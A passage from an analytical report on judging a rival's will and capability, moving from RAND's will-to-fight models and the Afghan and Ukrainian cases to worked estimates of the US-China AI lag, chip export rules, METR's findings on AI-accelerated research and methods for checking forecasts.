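Fifteen cases chosen this way can suggest which variables matter, but they cannot test the model. The researchers knew how each war had ended when they rated the will of the people fighting it. They call their coding "illustrative rather than authoritative".

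### Simulated soldiers who can run away

Most simulated soldiers in US military software obey every order and never panic. In *Human Behavior Representation Using the RAND Will to Fight Model*, Hodges, Connable and colleagues (2019) assessed 62 military and commercial games and simulations and found that the military ones had fallen behind the commercial ones. Soldiers in Close Combat, a commercial computer game, feel fear and sometimes disobey senseless orders or flee.

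The team added the general theory behind Close Combat's soldiers to an Army program, the Infantry Warrior Simulation. A simulated soldier who came under fire, or whose friends were hit, now became afraid and reacted according to his personality and experience. The team ran the same battles with and without this change, 7,840 times in total. Adding fear always changed the results. In one set of face-to-face battles, at least one soldier in ten fled. According to the paper, leaving out human behavior distorts results by 10 percent or more, often by 20 or 30 percent, and in a few cases by about 60 percent.

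This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a rule that lets soldiers run away will nearly always change a battle, so the hypothesis was almost certain to be confirmed. The experiment shows that the simulations are sensitive to the will to fight, but it can't show that the new results are closer to real combat. Hodges and colleagues concede that there are few data to check them against.

For a later version, the team modeled how will spreads among comrades. Each soldier has a will between 0 and 1, which changes from one moment to the next:

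new will = a × (average will of comrades) + (1 − a) × starting will

Here a is how much the soldier is influenced by others, and the average gives more weight to the comrades who influence him most. Suppose a soldier's will starts at 0.8 and his comrades' average is 0.3. If a is 0.5, his will falls to 0.55. If a is 0.9, it falls to 0.35. A unit that looks determined in a survey can therefore give up quickly when its neighbors do, and the survey would not show this unless it also measured how much the soldiers depended on one another.

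### Afghanistan and Ukraine

In July 2021 President Biden said 300,000 well-equipped Afghan soldiers and police faced about 75,000 Taliban, and he called a complete Taliban takeover highly unlikely. The Wall Street Journal had reported in June that US intelligence agencies thought the government could fall as soon as six months after American troops left. By August 11 officials were saying that Kabul might fall within 90 days. The Taliban entered the city on August 15, before the withdrawal was complete. Twenty-three embassy staff in Kabul had warned Washington in a July 13 cable that the government could collapse soon after the end of August.

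In May 2022, the US inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction judged that the most important cause of the Afghan army's collapse was the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors. The army had relied on US air strikes, and on foreign contractors to keep its own aircraft flying. Many soldiers also took the 2020 agreement between Washington and the Taliban as a sign that the Americans were handing over the country.

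Part of the error was in the troop count. Khalid Payenda, Afghanistan's last finance minister before the collapse, said afterwards that most of the 300,000 soldiers existed only on the payroll and that the true number might have been a sixth of that. If so, the government had about 50,000 soldiers against 75,000 Taliban fighters, rather than a four-to-one advantage. That makes it hard to say how much of the collapse was due to a lack of will.

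American officials made the opposite error about Ukraine. In early February 2022 General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full Russian invasion, according to Fox News. Russia invaded on February 24 and had withdrawn from around Kyiv by early April. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the Pentagon's intelligence agency, told senators in March that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and called this "a bad assessment on my part".

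RealClearWorld's *The Will to Fight* (2022) blames such forecasts on net assessments, which it says focus on manpower and weapons. The criticism is fair to many prewar tallies, though Marshall had objected to the same narrow focus in 1966.

Evidence of Ukrainians' will to fight was public. In a December 2021 poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, half of Ukrainians said they would resist an invasion of their own town, and a third said they would do so with weapons. The State Department's small intelligence bureau, which used opinion polls, judged that will more accurately than the larger agencies did. In May 2022 the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the agencies to review how they judged foreign forces, citing Afghanistan and Ukraine. Misjudging will was only part of the mistake about Ukraine. Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien, who studied outside experts' forecasts, concluded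 in 2024 that the experts had also greatly overrated the Russian army.

The agencies had missed a similar collapse in Iraq. National Intelligence University's *Fight Intelligence Failures* (2024) reports that they noticed the growing strength of the group that became Islamic State in 2013, but mostly missed the social causes that were weakening the Iraqi army's will. In 2014 a few thousand lightly armed fighters shattered four Iraqi divisions, according to *The Will to Fight and the Fate of Nations* (Connable and McNerney, 2018). This was less than three years after American troops had left and official assessments had called the army ready.

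American forecasts overestimated the Afghan and Iraqi armies and underestimated Ukraine's, so, as with the Soviet estimates, no single correction would have worked. RAND's 2018 study had already found that South Vietnam's will weakened when American support collapsed, a useful precedent for Afghanistan. But will varied within South Vietnam's army. In 1968, Connable recounts, the American commander called its 18th Division "miserable", but in April 1975, with the country falling, the division held off a force three times its size at Xuan Loc.

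### Why the models are easy to misuse

The RAND models don't assign weights to their factors. Connable says that no factor necessarily matters more than another, and that the analyst should assess them all and then decide which matter in the case at hand. This allows for differences between wars, but, as with national scorecards, changing the weights can reverse the result.

An analyst rating Ukraine in January 2022 would have found existential stakes and a growing sense of national identity, but also an army weaker than Russia's, a poor economy, a president who had lost much of his popularity, and allies who had ruled out sending troops. After Kyiv held, it seemed obvious that the stakes had mattered most. Analysts can guard against this hindsight only by writing down their ratings and weights beforehand.

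In *The Will to Fight*, Bills (2026), a US Air Force captain, complains that people often invoke "will to fight" but leave it "poorly defined and inconsistently applied". The phrase can also shift blame from those who built an army to those who served in it. When US Defense Secretary Ashton Carter said in 2015 that Iraqi forces had shown no will to fight, he did not address whether their officers had stolen their pay or whether anyone had sent them ammunition.

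An article in War on the Rocks, an American defense publication, objects that the work on soldiers misses politics. The Assad government in Syria had survived years of rebellion, and adding up the motives of individual soldiers couldn't explain why. RAND's national model answers part of this criticism, but analysts can also judge well without a model. CIA analysts wrote accurately about North Vietnam's determination from 1954 to 1974, yet American leaders went on believing they could break it. Connable thinks a clearer analytic structure might have made the CIA more convincing, which is possible, though leaders also ignore well-structured reports they dislike.

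Connable and McNerney admit that nobody will ever predict human behavior precisely. Their models are best used as a checklist that at least reminds an analyst to ask about allies or popular support before a war starts.

### The counterpart in an AI program

The counterpart of will to fight in an AI program is the leadership's willingness to keep committing money and chips, and accepting political and safety risks, when results disappoint or sanctions hurt the program. This is an analogy, and no one has validated a model of it. RAND's variables come from wars, and nothing shows that they explain persistence in technology.

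There is some reason to try it anyway. Connable has already extended the models to a "will to act" in competition short of war, although by that he means hostile measures against a rival. RAND's study also mentions one technology program, Pakistan's atomic bomb. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto reportedly said that his people would build one "even if we have to eat grass", and Pakistan kept funding it despite poverty and diplomatic isolation.

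Unlike a bomb, AI can make money, so a company that builds data centers to meet customer demand reveals little about its will. Persistence is evidence of will only when it requires sacrifice. A ministry that drops a failing chip design and funds a better one is showing the adaptability that RAND counts as strong will, even if the change looks like giving up.

| RAND's national variable | Indicator for an AI program |
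|---|---|
| Stakes | Leaders describe falling behind as a danger to the state, or only as lost growth |
| Cohesion | Ministries, provinces and companies keep the same priorities after a failure |
| Civil-military relations | Leading companies work for the armed forces willingly, under pressure or not at all |
| Popular support | Polls on AI, and protests over jobs and data centers |
| Allies | Partners keep supplying chips and equipment when it costs them sales |
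| Economic leverage | Inputs the state can deny its rival |
| Military capabilities | The lag on held-out benchmarks, and whether leaders think they can close it |
| Government type | Who can stop the spending: voters, courts, investors or one leader |
| National identity | Officials and the public treat success in AI as a matter of national pride |
| Economic resilience | Cash and borrowing capacity in a recession |
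| Conflict duration | Years of spending without profit |
| Engagement | Deals with foreign suppliers, or with the rival on limits |
| Indoctrination and messaging | How leaders explain failures, layoffs and accidents |
| Economic pressures | The response to new sanctions: more funding, workarounds or concessions |
| Casualties | Bankruptcies, lost jobs and harm from accidents, and whether spending continues |

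Casualties are the part of research on will to fight that applies least to AI competition, because money can replace a bankrupt chip company but not a dead soldier. Government type does little to distinguish the United States from China, since McNerney and colleagues found that strong democracies and totalitarian states both sustain their will to fight better than states that mix democracy with autocracy.

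### Does Beijing want general AI or widespread use?

Some analysts think Beijing cares mainly about putting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices, rather than building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people can. The AI Plus targets fit this view. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that AI development should be oriented toward applications. If these analysts are right, Beijing might readily accept a lasting lag in frontier models.

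Others think Beijing is pursuing both. In April 2023 a Politburo meeting called on officials to take the development of AGI seriously. William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou of CSET described in January 2025 how institutes in Wuhan were working toward AGI by routes other than large language models, including AI that learns by acting in the physical world. Companies are more explicit. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was the company's main objective.

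Beijing's sacrifices are better evidence of its resolve than its speeches, which are easy to make. It is clearly determined to make its own chips. In 2022, after HSMC and other chip projects had failed, investigators detained senior managers of the national chip fund on suspicion of corruption. Two years later Beijing still set up a third phase of the fund with 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two phases together. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, the internet regulator told large companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, giving up computing power that China could legally have had.

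That decision helped Huawei at the expense of frontier model developers, which suggests that Beijing puts chip independence first. But Beijing also seems to have let Alibaba and ByteDance train on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which it would have had little reason to do if it were indifferent to frontier models.

Beijing has also been willing to sacrifice economic value for political control. Its campaign against technology companies from late 2020 to 2022 helped wipe more than $1 trillion from their market value. But it loosened its proposed rules on generative AI when they threatened to stop development. The April 2023 draft required everything a model generated to be true and accurate. The final version, in force that August, required only effective measures to improve accuracy and exempted models not offered to the public.

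The view that Beijing pursues both aims fits this record better. Most evidence that it wants widespread use of AI doesn't count against its also pursuing AGI, since a state can fund AGI research while subsidizing robots. But Beijing doesn't give the two aims equal priority. The state pays mainly for chips and adoption, while companies pay for most frontier models. How long China keeps pushing at the frontier therefore depends heavily on Alibaba, ByteDance and the investors behind smaller developers, and it is unclear whether Beijing would rescue them if they ran out of money.

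Beijing would show a will to reach the frontier more clearly by reserving scarce chips for one or two developers, or by paying to restart a failed training run, than by issuing another policy document. The new American chip rules may force it to decide whether to concentrate its chips. The stakes can also rise suddenly, as they did for Iraqis when Iran invaded. Mythos may have raised them for Beijing by exposing Chinese networks.

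### Whether the United States would keep going

The US government's declared aim is simpler. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan is titled *Winning the Race*. But the government hasn't adopted the most ambitious proposal of this kind, a Manhattan Project-style program for AGI that a congressional commission on China recommended in November 2024. American companies and their investors pay for most of the country's AI development.

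The big American technology companies have kept spending through one shock. After DeepSeek's R1 made Nvidia's shares fall sharply, investors asked why anyone needed so many chips. Within about ten days, Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon had confirmed or announced plans to spend more than $300 billion between them in 2025. All four were very profitable, so this was a mild test of their commitment. Several years of poor returns would be a harder test, because shareholders and lenders can withdraw their money without a vote in Congress.

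The US government has wavered on denying chips to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20. By August it was allowing them in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December it agreed to allow the much stronger H200 for 25 percent. In November 2026 it tightened the rules on rented chips. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that American restrictions last until a company with influence in Washington objects.

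Popular support for a rapid AI push is weaker than the official language suggests. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 percent preferred developing AI as fast as possible. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The research project Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of data center projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed by early 2025.

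In 2026 support for slowing down spread to the heads of the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said such work need not wait for one. The Associated Press reported that subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, arguing that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some wanted training to stop.

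How much this means depends on what the companies give up. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk started an AI company of his own that year. The executives' position in 2026 looks conditional in RAND's sense, except that the condition is what competitors do. A company that holds back a model also hasn't necessarily slowed down, since it can keep using the model for research.

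Slowing down for safety is also different from losing the will to compete. According to RAND's study, the will to stop an unreasonable war can matter more than the will to continue it, and can be harder to find. A state that pauses after a dangerous test may be judging the risk soundly, and could resume quickly if a rival pulled ahead.

China has advocates of restraint too. Andrew Yao, the country's most honored computer scientist, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it. But Chinese citizens can't vote on AI policy or block a data center in court as easily as Americans can, so it is harder for outsiders to tell how much support he has.

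Scoring all 15 variables for both countries would give false precision. Asking what each country would probably do after a particular shock is more useful. The answers are judgments, and those about accidents are the weakest, because neither country has yet had a very serious one.

| Shock | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of poor returns | State money for chips continues, while private developers shrink or merge | Investors cut spending sharply, though the richest companies continue |
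| Much tighter chip supply | More money for domestic chips, and more training abroad where possible | Little effect, unless Taiwan's factories stop |
| A serious accident caused by AI | Quick limits on public services, with research continuing out of sight | Lawsuits, new rules and perhaps a pause by some companies |
| The rival takes a clear lead | More state direction, and scarce chips reserved for the best developers | Less support for slowing down, and more government money |

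A Chinese analyst who reads the American debate about slowing down as a loss of nerve could repeat a German mistake. Connable recounts that in 1916 German intelligence officers saw French troops leaving the front line on ordinary rotation and took many of them for deserters. Their commander, Erich von Falkenhayn, concluded that one hard attack at Verdun would break France, but France held out through ten months of fighting. American analysts could make a similar mistake about China. Its officials hide their disagreements, so the lack of public debate there about slowing down is poor evidence that nobody in Beijing wants to.

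## Combine the evidence into one estimate and check it

By this stage an analyst has a measured lag, a range for the rival's chips, a list of unreliable reports and some opinions about the rival's managers, officers and leaders. Most of the adjustments would be mistakes if the analyst adjusted the lag once for each of the other items.

If tests put a rival six months behind, that lag already includes the effects of its chip shortage, its managers' waste of chips, and any gain from copying a competitor's answers. An analyst who adds three months for the shortage and two for the waste will report eleven months and count both handicaps twice. A company's false claims about its chips don't change the measured lag, because its score depends on the chips it actually had.

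Corrections therefore apply only to what nobody has observed, mainly unreleased models, military use and the future. A benchmark also doesn't show how many copies of a model a country can run at once, which depends on its chips. Chip counts still help estimate how many networks a hacking unit could attack in a week, or how many AI agents a laboratory could put to work on research.

### A worked estimate for December 2026

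The figures in this example are illustrative. Each range should contain the truth about eight times in ten.

**Best model.** The question is how long ago an American developer had a model, released or not, as good as the best one any Chinese developer has now. Tests of released models put China four to eight months behind, so the example starts from six. Companies also finish models before they release them, and the length of that head start differs between the two sides:

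lag = lag between released models + American head start − Chinese head start

The American head start is probably longer. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI would hardly worry about releasing their strongest internal models if those were much like the public ones. Chinese developers need publicity and customers, and they often release a model soon after training it, though they hold some back too. With three months for the American head start and one for the Chinese,

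6 + 3 − 1 = 8 months

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Resulting lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag between released models | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months | 6–10 months |
| American head start | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 6–11 months |
| Chinese head start | 0 | 1 month | 3 months | 6–9 months |

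If the errors are independent, their squares add, and the combined range is about 5 to 12 months. The American head start moves the answer most, and outsiders know least about it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, shows how large the surprise can be. It converts the model's benchmark scores into a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later, came out at

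12 × 2^2.86 ≈ 87 hours

The 87 hours were converted from other scores, not measured directly. Still, an analyst who looked only at released models on the day before the announcement would have missed more than half a year of ordinary progress.

**Cyber.** Here the question is how far Chinese state hackers are behind the best American models at building complete attacks. Tests of released models suggest about five months (four to seven), and the same head starts apply. A hacking unit adopts a new model within weeks in either country, so adoption adds nothing. But Chinese hackers are not limited to Chinese models. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a CNAS paper, cites an Anthropic report about a probably Chinese group that used Anthropic's own system to run an almost fully automated campaign. Allowing one month for such access, with a range of zero to three,

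5 + 3 − 1 − 1 = 6 months

and the range is about 2 to 10 months. Once again the American head start matters most.

**Military use.** No test measures military use, so the estimate has to come from the pace of adoption. The US military took about five years, from 2020 to 2025, to go from building exercises around its Maven targeting system to using it widely. The PLA was still buying mostly prototypes in 2024, so at the American pace it would reach similar use in 2029. A discount for the PLA's organization is legitimate here because nobody has observed how well it will manage adoption. Adding one year for this gives 2030, five years after the Americans. If adoption takes three to ten years from 2024, the lag is two to nine years. Eliminating the six-month lag in models would barely change this estimate.

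A lag in years also says little about a particular war. The PLA would be looking for ships near its own coast, close to its own radars and airfields. For the question set earlier, whether it could use AI to locate 80 percent of ships every hour during a blockade in 2028, the analyst needs a probability. If there is a 25 percent chance that ordinary units will rely on such a system by then, and a 50 percent chance that the system then meets the standard despite jamming,

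0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 12 percent

With 10 and 30 percent the answer falls to 3 percent, and with 50 and 80 percent it rises to 40.

| Question | Central estimate | Range | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, released or not | 8 months behind | 5–12 months | How long American companies hold models back |
| Building cyberattacks | 6 months behind | 2–10 months | The same |
| Wide military use of AI targeting | 5 years behind | 2–9 years | How fast the PLA adopts |
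| Tracking ships in a 2028 blockade | 12 percent chance | 3–40 percent | Whether ordinary units have the system in time |

An analyst with a limited budget would learn more from evidence about what American companies keep private, and from watching what PLA units do after they receive a prototype, than from better benchmarks, which would only slightly improve any of these estimates.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

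The estimates so far describe one month. Whether the lag grows depends on how fast each side is improving. The best evidence on the American side is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

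This is based on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

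Some evidence weakens the finding. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take much of the argument on trust. METR says its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret that evidence.

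Adding the American speed-up to the lag measured in 2026 would count it twice. The speed-up began in late 2025, so every 2026 test of a Chinese model already compares it with the faster American frontier. If Chinese developers had kept to their old pace, their lag would have grown from seven months in October 2025 to about eight by July 2026. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind. The difference is small enough to be an accident of the tests, but it is not evidence that the Americans were pulling away, and Chinese developers may have sped up as well.

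For the future, the analyst needs only the ratio of the two speeds:

lag after t months = lag now + t × (1 − Chinese speed ÷ American speed)

Starting from eight months in December 2026, the lag a year later would be:

| Chinese speed as a share of American speed | Lag in December 2027 |
|---|---|
| 125 percent | 5 months |
| 100 percent | 8 months |
| 75 percent | 11 months |
| 50 percent | 14 months |

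Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who took no part in the assessment, thinks the American speed could itself keep rising. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that better methods are only one source of progress, the other being more training compute. Doubling overall progress through methods alone would require methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Methods in turn depend on research labor and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally,

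speed of improvement in methods = √(labor × compute for experiments)

so with compute fixed, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. She allows for ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve.

That match is weak support, since people judge their own productivity badly. Under the formula, a rival with a fifth of the compute for experiments would need five times the research labor to keep pace, and AI labor needs chips too. If Cotra is right, a chip shortage will hurt Chinese developers more in 2027 than it did in 2025. Z.ai's recent models are evidence against this, because the company has improved them a good deal without training a larger base model.

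### The November chip rule

The United States is also trying to slow China's AI program. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on November 19, 2026. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting around export controls by renting computing power in other countries.

Sellers now need a license to supply advanced chips when they know that a data center, anywhere in the world, will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is roughly

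12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips of about the same rating to train V3. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, but a Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. Those chips would be adequate for serving users but poor for training a large model. The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

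The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports early signs of the effect. People familiar with the matter said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. One source attributed part of the delay to American companies' better safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

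A release gap that doubles does not mean a lag that doubles. Between two releases the rival stands still while the leader moves, so the lag grows by a month every month and drops again when the next model comes out:

average lag = lag on release day + half the time between releases

If Moonshot were China's only developer, going from six months between releases to twelve would raise the average lag by three months. With three equally good developers releasing in turn, China would have a new model every four months instead of every two, and the average lag would rise by only one month. A model trained with less compute might also be further behind on its release day, which the formula leaves out.

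The reports rely on anonymous sources, and a Chinese company under new restrictions may want Beijing to hear that it needs help. In the same week, Z.ai also released GLM-5.4, which reuses an older base of 750 billion parameters. The company says a design change lets it match models roughly three or four times as large. If that is true, Z.ai has found a partial substitute for chips, as Soviet managers found one for good uranium ore.

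### Each program feeds the other

The American and Chinese programs depend on each other, so changes in one affect the other, but the table of speeds treats them as separate. Chinese developers train on American chips and on the outputs of American models. American companies have built products and even security responses on Chinese open-weight models, and American laboratories employ many researchers who grew up in China.

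Suppose half of China's progress comes from copying American work in some form, and that half speeds up or slows down with the Americans. Taking each side's old pace as 1, an American doubling raises the Chinese speed to

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5

which is 75 percent of the American speed, so the lag grows by three months in a year. If American companies stopped all copying, Chinese speed would fall to 0.5, a quarter of theirs, and the lag would grow by nine months. A complete stop is unlikely, since published methods and public models would still be there to learn from. An American pause would also slow China, to half its old pace in this example, which people who fear that a pause would hand China the lead tend to leave out. The half is invented, but an estimate of that share would be more useful to a forecaster than another count of Chinese chips.

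Rented chips can also move from one country's companies to the other's. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers have begun looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting one advanced Nvidia chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. If American companies replace the Chinese customers, the rule reduces China's compute and adds to America's.

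### Checks before anyone relies on the estimate

Analysts tend to defend a number they have put this much work into, so they need to have the checks in place before they publish it.

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, recommended listing the competing explanations and looking for evidence that fits one and not the others. Evidence that fits all of them doesn't help choose among them, however much of it there is. China's steady lag has at least three possible explanations. Chinese developers may depend on copying American models, they may be very good at improving methods, or they may have more compute than anyone has counted. High scores on public tests fit all three, so they can't show which is right.

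The February deadline is a better test, because American safeguards against distillation tightened before it and the loss of rented chips would mostly come after it.

| What happens | Copying | Better methods | Hidden compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese releases slow down before February 17 | Expected | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| They slow down only afterward | Unlikely | Unlikely | Expected |
| They stay on schedule through 2027 | Unlikely | Expected | Possible, if the chips are smuggled |

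Suppose the analyst starts with each explanation at one third and thinks a slowdown before February would have a 60 percent chance if copying is the main cause and 20 percent under either of the others. After seeing one, the chance that copying is the main cause is

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 60 percent

The GLM-5.5 delay is a first hint in that direction, but the evidence comes largely from one anonymous source, and all three causes probably contribute.

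A second team should argue the opposite case, and its members should disagree among themselves, unlike Team B's. An estimate of the American lead can be challenged from two directions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as a sign that AI systems may be improving themselves without much human help within a year, which could turn a lead of months into a decisive one. Others think the lead has nearly gone. Each side should have to use the same evidence as the original analyst and commit to forecasts that could prove it wrong.

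The forecasts need dates, probabilities and an agreed way of telling who was right. The probabilities here are again only examples.

| Forecast | Probability | What a wrong guess would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai releases GLM-5.5 by March 31, 2027 | 55 percent | Copying or rented chips mattered more than expected |
| Moonshot releases a major successor to Kimi K3 by March 31, 2027 | 50 percent | If it does, the chip rule has had little effect so far |
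| CAISI or UK AISI finds the best Chinese model at least nine months behind during 2027 | 35 percent | The central lag is too short |
| A Chinese open-weight model completes UK AISI's 32-step network attack in at least half its attempts by the end of 2027 | 85 percent | Chinese cyber skill is harder to extend than it looked |
| The chip rule's threshold is no higher on November 19, 2027 | 65 percent | Chinese compute in 2028 needs a higher estimate |

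A simple way to grade them is the Brier score, the average of

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 85 percent to something that happened scores 0.02, and one who gave 85 percent to something that did not scores 0.72. Answering 50 percent every time earns 0.25, so an analyst who does worse than that would have done better to shrug. The score should also beat a dull rule such as "the lag will stay where it is". The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some 82,000 probability estimates from 284 experts on politics and economics, and in 2005 reported that simple extrapolation often did better than they had.

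Five forecasts are too few to show skill, since a careful analyst can be unlucky with most of them. An assessment program needs dozens each year to learn from its record, and the same people should review the forecasts and their ranges on a fixed date. If eight in ten of the true values fall inside the analyst's 80 percent ranges, the ranges are well calibrated. If only four do, the analyst is overconfident and should widen the next set. Someone other than the forecaster should determine the actual outcomes, which the CIA's long record on Soviet growth did not ensure.

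Published forecasts can be checked the same way. In June 2026, Remler expected that Chinese models might reach the point of speeding up real cyberattacks that year. Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, suggests he was right.

### How alarm and comfort get in

Remler's correct forecast appears next to a chart titled "A Widening Cyber Gap", which shows American models pulling ahead of Chinese ones. The two are consistent because the Chinese models fell further behind but still became good enough to do harm. He argues that analysts should measure what Chinese systems can do as well as how far they trail, because officials who follow rankings grow complacent when the American lead widens and lose heart when it shrinks.

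For cyber defense he is clearly right. A hospital needs to know whether attackers can get a model that breaks into hospitals, whether or not the Americans have a better one. But measures of absolute capability can also inflate a threat if the analyst lists what a model can do and leaves out what defenders can do with it. Net assessment exists to consider both. His chart also combines scores from a standard test run by outsiders, developers' own reports and a government agency, which used different tools and different sets of tasks.

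Press accounts of the AI contest between the United States and China swing widely. In late July 2026, after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) said the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. It appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Despite its title, ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had slipped from third to ninth in one ranking by mid-September as American companies released new models. In November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described Chinese developers as threatened by American restrictions. Throughout this period, government testers put the Chinese lag at four to eight months. Most of the change in press accounts reflected which side had released a model most recently.

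Several groups benefit from an alarming estimate of a rival's AI program. Companies that want lighter rules can point to a rival just behind them, agencies can ask for larger budgets, and American laboratories can ask for limits on Chinese open-weight models, which compete with their products. A reassuring estimate helps officials who want credit for export controls and companies that would rather not discuss how fast their own systems are improving.

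Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is an American example. In the public version, the company said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

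The figure of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its amended securities filing of November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The August sentence was probably true as written, but it left readers less worried than the company's own analysts were.

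Analysts can err in the same way without any motive. A "could" in the body of a paper may become a "will" in the summary, or a worst case prepared for planning may become the expected case in later briefings. BIS's announcement of the chip rule calls ordinary AI chips "super intelligence" chips, which makes any sale of them sound reckless. Analysts can guard against this by including the original question and range whenever they cite the number, and by asking before publication whether they would have accepted evidence of the same quality for the opposite conclusion.

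### Stating the question and the confidence

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, said in October 2026 that the American lead "nets out to probably somewhere in the order of six months or so". His estimate agrees with the tests, but The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) does not record which models he meant, on what tasks, or whether he counted unreleased ones. With the head starts used above, the gap between released models and the gap between the best models in existence differ by about two months, so it matters which one he meant.

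Sullivan credited the six-month lead largely to chips, but a listener could easily count the chip advantage again as a reason to think the lead is longer. He also said that China makes about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, and that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40 percent. The article does not make clear what the 40 percent is a share of. In ChinaTalk's count, imported, smuggled and rented chips together only triple what China has from its own industry, so a tenfold rise is hard to explain.

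| Estimate | What it states | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chow, July 2026 | The lead has seemingly shrunk to weeks | Which tests, and who ran them |
| Sullivan, October 2026 | A lead of about six months "at the frontier" | Released or unreleased models, which tasks, any range |
| Bajraktari, at the same event | Increasingly "neck and neck", with the United States ahead | Any quantity |
| Remler, June 2026 | Leading Chinese models solve about 50 percent of a hard software test, against more than 55 percent for American ones | How the defenders would do |
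| METR, November 2026 | One company, well-specified tasks, two stated periods, about twice as fast, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise | Messier work, and most of the evidence |

METR's estimate is the most useful of these because a reader can tell what would prove it wrong, though it is also the hardest to quote in a speech. Remler offers thresholds where others offer a lag, and those can be checked too. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow that he didn't think "anybody truly knows what's going on", which is honest but gives an official no basis for planning a budget.

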